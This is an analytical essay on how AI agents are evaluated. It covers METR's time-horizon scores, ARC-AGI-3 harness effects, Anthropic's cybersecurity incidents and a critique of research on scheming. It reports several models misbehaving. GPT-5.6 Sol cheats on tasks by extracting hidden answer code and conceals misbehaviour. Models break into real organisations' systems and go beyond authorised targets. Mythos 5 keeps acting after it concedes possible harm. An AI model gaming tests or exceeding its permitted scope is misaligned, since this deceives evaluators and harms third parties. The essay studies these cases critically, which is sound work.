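METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports an agent's ability as a 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people would need for tasks the agent has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the agent can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. If an agent completed nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half of the four-hour tasks and few of the longer ones, its horizon would be about four hours.

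METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and calculated three very different time horizons from the same runs, depending on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat.

| How METR counts attempts to cheat | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

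METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts to cheat removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks, far longer than any task in the test.

METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same agent program.

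Nobody could get the figure of 11.3 hours from a neutral record of commands and results alone. Such a record might include the line "opened the source file and printed its contents". Opening the file was cheating if the task was to work out what a program does without looking at its code, but part of the job if the task was to find a fault in the code. A scorer who ignored this difference and checked only whether the final output passed the tests would get the figure of over 270 hours.

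A tester could write a rule into the scoring program so that opening certain files counts as failure. This works for tricks that somebody has foreseen, but an agent may exploit a bug that nobody knew about. A person then has to judge whether the agent did the task or got round it, which requires knowing what the task was for.

METR's definition still requires less than the ordinary meaning of "cheat". Most teachers would not call a pupil a cheat if he brought notes to an exam because he had misread the instructions. In Anscombe's terms, he brought the notes intentionally but did not intentionally break the rule. METR thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat, so some of the attempts may have been more like misreadings. A tester could check by stating the prohibition more plainly and seeing whether the attempts stop. Evidence of concealment would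 also help, because someone who has merely misread a rule has no reason to hide what he did. METR lists concealing misbehaviour among the model's tendencies, citing its own observations and incidents that OpenAI reported to it.

Counting an attempt to cheat as a failure can also understate a model's ability. A student who steals the answer sheet deserves no marks, but the theft doesn't show that she couldn't have solved the problems. METR therefore relied on OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.) Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post from November, that the capabilities relevant to AI research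 are also getting harder to measure.

### Which system solved the games

The same model can also get very different scores when nobody suspects cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. ARC-AGI-2 shows solved examples, but in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to try out the controls, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can solve all of the games.

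In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored at best 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the program that shows a model the state of the game, passes the model's moves to the game and determines what the model can carry over from one move to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model in both harnesses with different amounts of reasoning before each move.

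| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features that condense long conversations and preserve the model's earlier reasoning in a form ARC Prize can't read. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with this harness and no reasoning setting than with the Standard harness and the maximum setting. Most of the difference in scores therefore seems to come from what the system could retain.

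Chen and colleagues' advice to name the system applies to Astra's two scores. The 99.9% supports a claim about Astra with its developer's memory features, and the 62.7% supports one about Astra with a notebook. Someone might still treat 99.9% as the true measure of Astra's understanding, because the lower score may reflect poor notes. Similarly, a chess player who forgets everything between moves except what she has written on a card might lose because of her notes and not her grasp of chess. The people who played the games for comparison could remember what they had already tried, so the second harness is closer to their conditions in this respect. But their memories are part of them, whereas Astra's depends on software that a customer may or may not use.

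ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. People have mixed them up. TNW admits that its coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, also scored higher with a different harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

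ARC Prize also counted actions. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. A system that pressed buttons at random would need many more. In a separate trial, Astra could write and run code. It built a program to navigate a maze, added rules for the guards and patrols it met, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is fairly good evidence that it had worked out how the game behaves. ARC Prize writes that once a leading model "understands" (its quotation marks) the mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

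The claim covers only a small part of what people do when they understand a situation. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize says that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the score of 99.9% and then claims "substantial improvements in understanding user intent". The games involve no user whose intentions a player could misunderstand. OpenAI supports the claim about user intent with a different test, which gave models difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. This test is more relevant, but it covers only one of the many ways an agent can misunderstand what somebody wants.

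### Whether the models took it for an exercise

An agent can carry out a plan competently and still be wrong about its situation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that three of the company's models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Each model's task was to find a piece of hidden information belonging to a fictional target. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic wrote that the models had acted on a false belief about their situation.

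In September, after more research, Anthropic partly retracted this explanation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it expressed regret for making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. The three models turned out to differ.

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything it met was simulated. To test whether it could have recognised a real system, researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but Mythos 5 had clearly said so in only 1% of cases during the run. The researchers then went back to a point just before it committed to a harmful plan, added evidence that the system was real, and let it continue. The rate at which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but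 it was no less likely to act. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from following its original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

Mythos 5 seems neither to have simply taken the situation for an exercise, since the additional evidence should then have made more difference, nor to have known all along that the target was real and not cared, since the unambiguous statement should then have made less. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing, and that its interpretation of the evidence was perhaps not entirely genuine. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, but considers the results inconclusive.

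When researchers interrupted copies of Claude Opus 4.7's run to ask whether the target was a real company, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission. In the original run, it had reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because it could reach the company's website from the test network and the company's name matched that of its fictional target.

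In July, Anthropic singled out the third model, an internal research model, because it stopped when it recognised a real company. In September, researchers replayed the run many times from that point, allowing up to ten actions per replay, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. It never stopped when they made the company look fictitious, so recognising a real company had some effect. But the original run was lucky, and anyone who took it as typical of how the model responds to such evidence would have been misled.

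### What went wrong with talking apes

A year earlier, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, had warned against relying on such single cases. The paper compares research on AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe much like a child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Admirers thought she had composed a new name for it, but she might have made one sign for the water and another for the bird.

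The psychologist Herb Terrace was initially enthusiastic about teaching signs to his chimpanzee, Nim. He recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers, and after many hours of watching the videos, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Early in the twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans had seemed to answer sums by stamping a hoof, until somebody discovered that he was responding to his trainer's breathing. Terrace also proposed that Nim made signs for things he wanted, more or less at random, until he got them. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, most of them repetitions of "give", "orange", "me" and "eat".

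Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on whether models "scheme", meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. They object that this research relies on striking anecdotes, lacks control conditions and a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as having beliefs and desires without enough evidence. They still credit models with some abilities, saying, for instance, that an AI system was the first non-human agent to master natural language.

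Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a recent 141-hour test in the video game Minecraft. An explosion destroyed Astra's equipment, and the company running the test wrote that the model then "appeared defeated" and did almost nothing but farm potatoes for hours. Farming may also have been a safe way to get food without equipment. One run, however long, can't show which explanation is right. Somebody would have to replay the game from that point several times, sometimes with the equipment restored.

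Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. Nobody can tell from one call whether he is cheating or mistaken, but a pattern over many points would show which. The same is true of an agent that opens a forbidden file.

Their criticism also applies to Anthropic's 79%. They discuss a paper that found models could often tell whether a transcript came from a test, and concluded that models know when they are being tested. In their view, this confuses sorting other people's transcripts with being aware of one's own situation. Similarly, copies of Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system when asked about them one at a time, but this doesn't show that Mythos 5 recognised them during the run. The 79% is better evidence that Mythos 5 had an ability it failed to use.

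Asking a model directly raises the Clever Hans problem again, because the question may suggest the answer. Anthropic found that asking "What's going on?" often produced a different response from asking "Are you connected to the real internet?" When researchers told Mythos 5 that nobody would read its reply, the rate at which it admitted that it might be doing real harm rose from 13% to 27%.

### What neutral wording would leave out

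Researchers could respond to these warnings by reporting only what the system produced, without words such as "believed" and "cheated", but this would also lose information. If METR did not distinguish cheating from solving a task, it would be left with the score of over 270 hours. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such words may be part of a reasonable description of what a model did.

In replays of the original run, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company about 69% of the time. When researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the rate was about 67%. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. A stronger note from the operator reduced it to zero.

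"It acted because it took itself to have permission" explains why the notice and the note had similar effects while the company record had none. It also predicts the effect of messages nobody has tried, such as a letter from the company's lawyer. Someone could report the four percentages without mentioning belief, but they would miss this pattern, as Dennett's Martians missed a similar one in the stockbroker's behaviour.

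A simpler explanation is that Opus 4.7 obeys any prominent prohibition. Researchers could compare the two explanations by adding a notice that forbids something irrelevant, such as copying the company's logo. If the attacks became just as rare, the model's view of what it is permitted to do would not explain the change. An intentional description is useful to the extent that it leads to predictions like this one and somebody checks them. Describing the model as "defeated" might also pass such a test, but nobody has reported one.

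### Whether acting strengthens the claim

Agents could give the most support to the view that rich enough behaviour constitutes or demonstrates understanding. A system cannot get through an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people need by relying on a stored list of answers or a single verbal clue. Yet long runs provide less evidence than their length suggests. Each run in Anthropic's investigation involved between 10 and 34 hours of work, and the one by Mythos 5 contained nearly 1,900 actions. Mythos 5 concluded early on that the internet was simulated and carried that conclusion into almost everything that followed, so its actions were not separate tests of whether it understood its situation. A hundred short, unrelated tasks might have revealed more about how it judges such situations.

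Those who look to the surroundings care about how the agent responds to correction. In another experiment, researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since. A new employee who forgot a rule three steps after agreeing to it would not have taken it in, though people absorbed in a task can be forgetful too. When Mythos 5 conceded that its actions might do harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

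The incidents had real consequences, but for other people rather than for the models. Anthropic informed the organisations and accepted responsibility, as a dog's owner would if it bit someone. Stokhof's account requires a speaker to be able to justify what she says, so on that account the incidents do little to show that the models were accountable. They do show that the models' outputs, unlike the letter C, had effects beyond the test.

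An agent that acts can connect words with the things it uses, which answers part of Bender and Koller's argument. This ability does not answer Searle's argument, because the man in his room could follow rules for steering a robot as blindly as he follows rules for Chinese. It also does not satisfy those who think understanding requires conscious experience.

Agents' tasks resemble the work that people want done, which makes it easier for a test designer to argue that the score measures something useful. But the score may change with the harness and with somebody's judgement about cheating, so the designer has to report both. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which would make good conduct in a simulated task weaker evidence of how the agent will act in a real one. OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage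 quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

There can be good grounds for saying that an agent understands how to do a task but not for saying that it understands its situation. A removal crew that efficiently empties the wrong house understands furniture removal but is mistaken about the address. Some would likewise say that Mythos 5 misread its situation. The word "misread" implies that Mythos 5 is able to read situations correctly, and the copies that recognised most of the evidence as real give this description some support.
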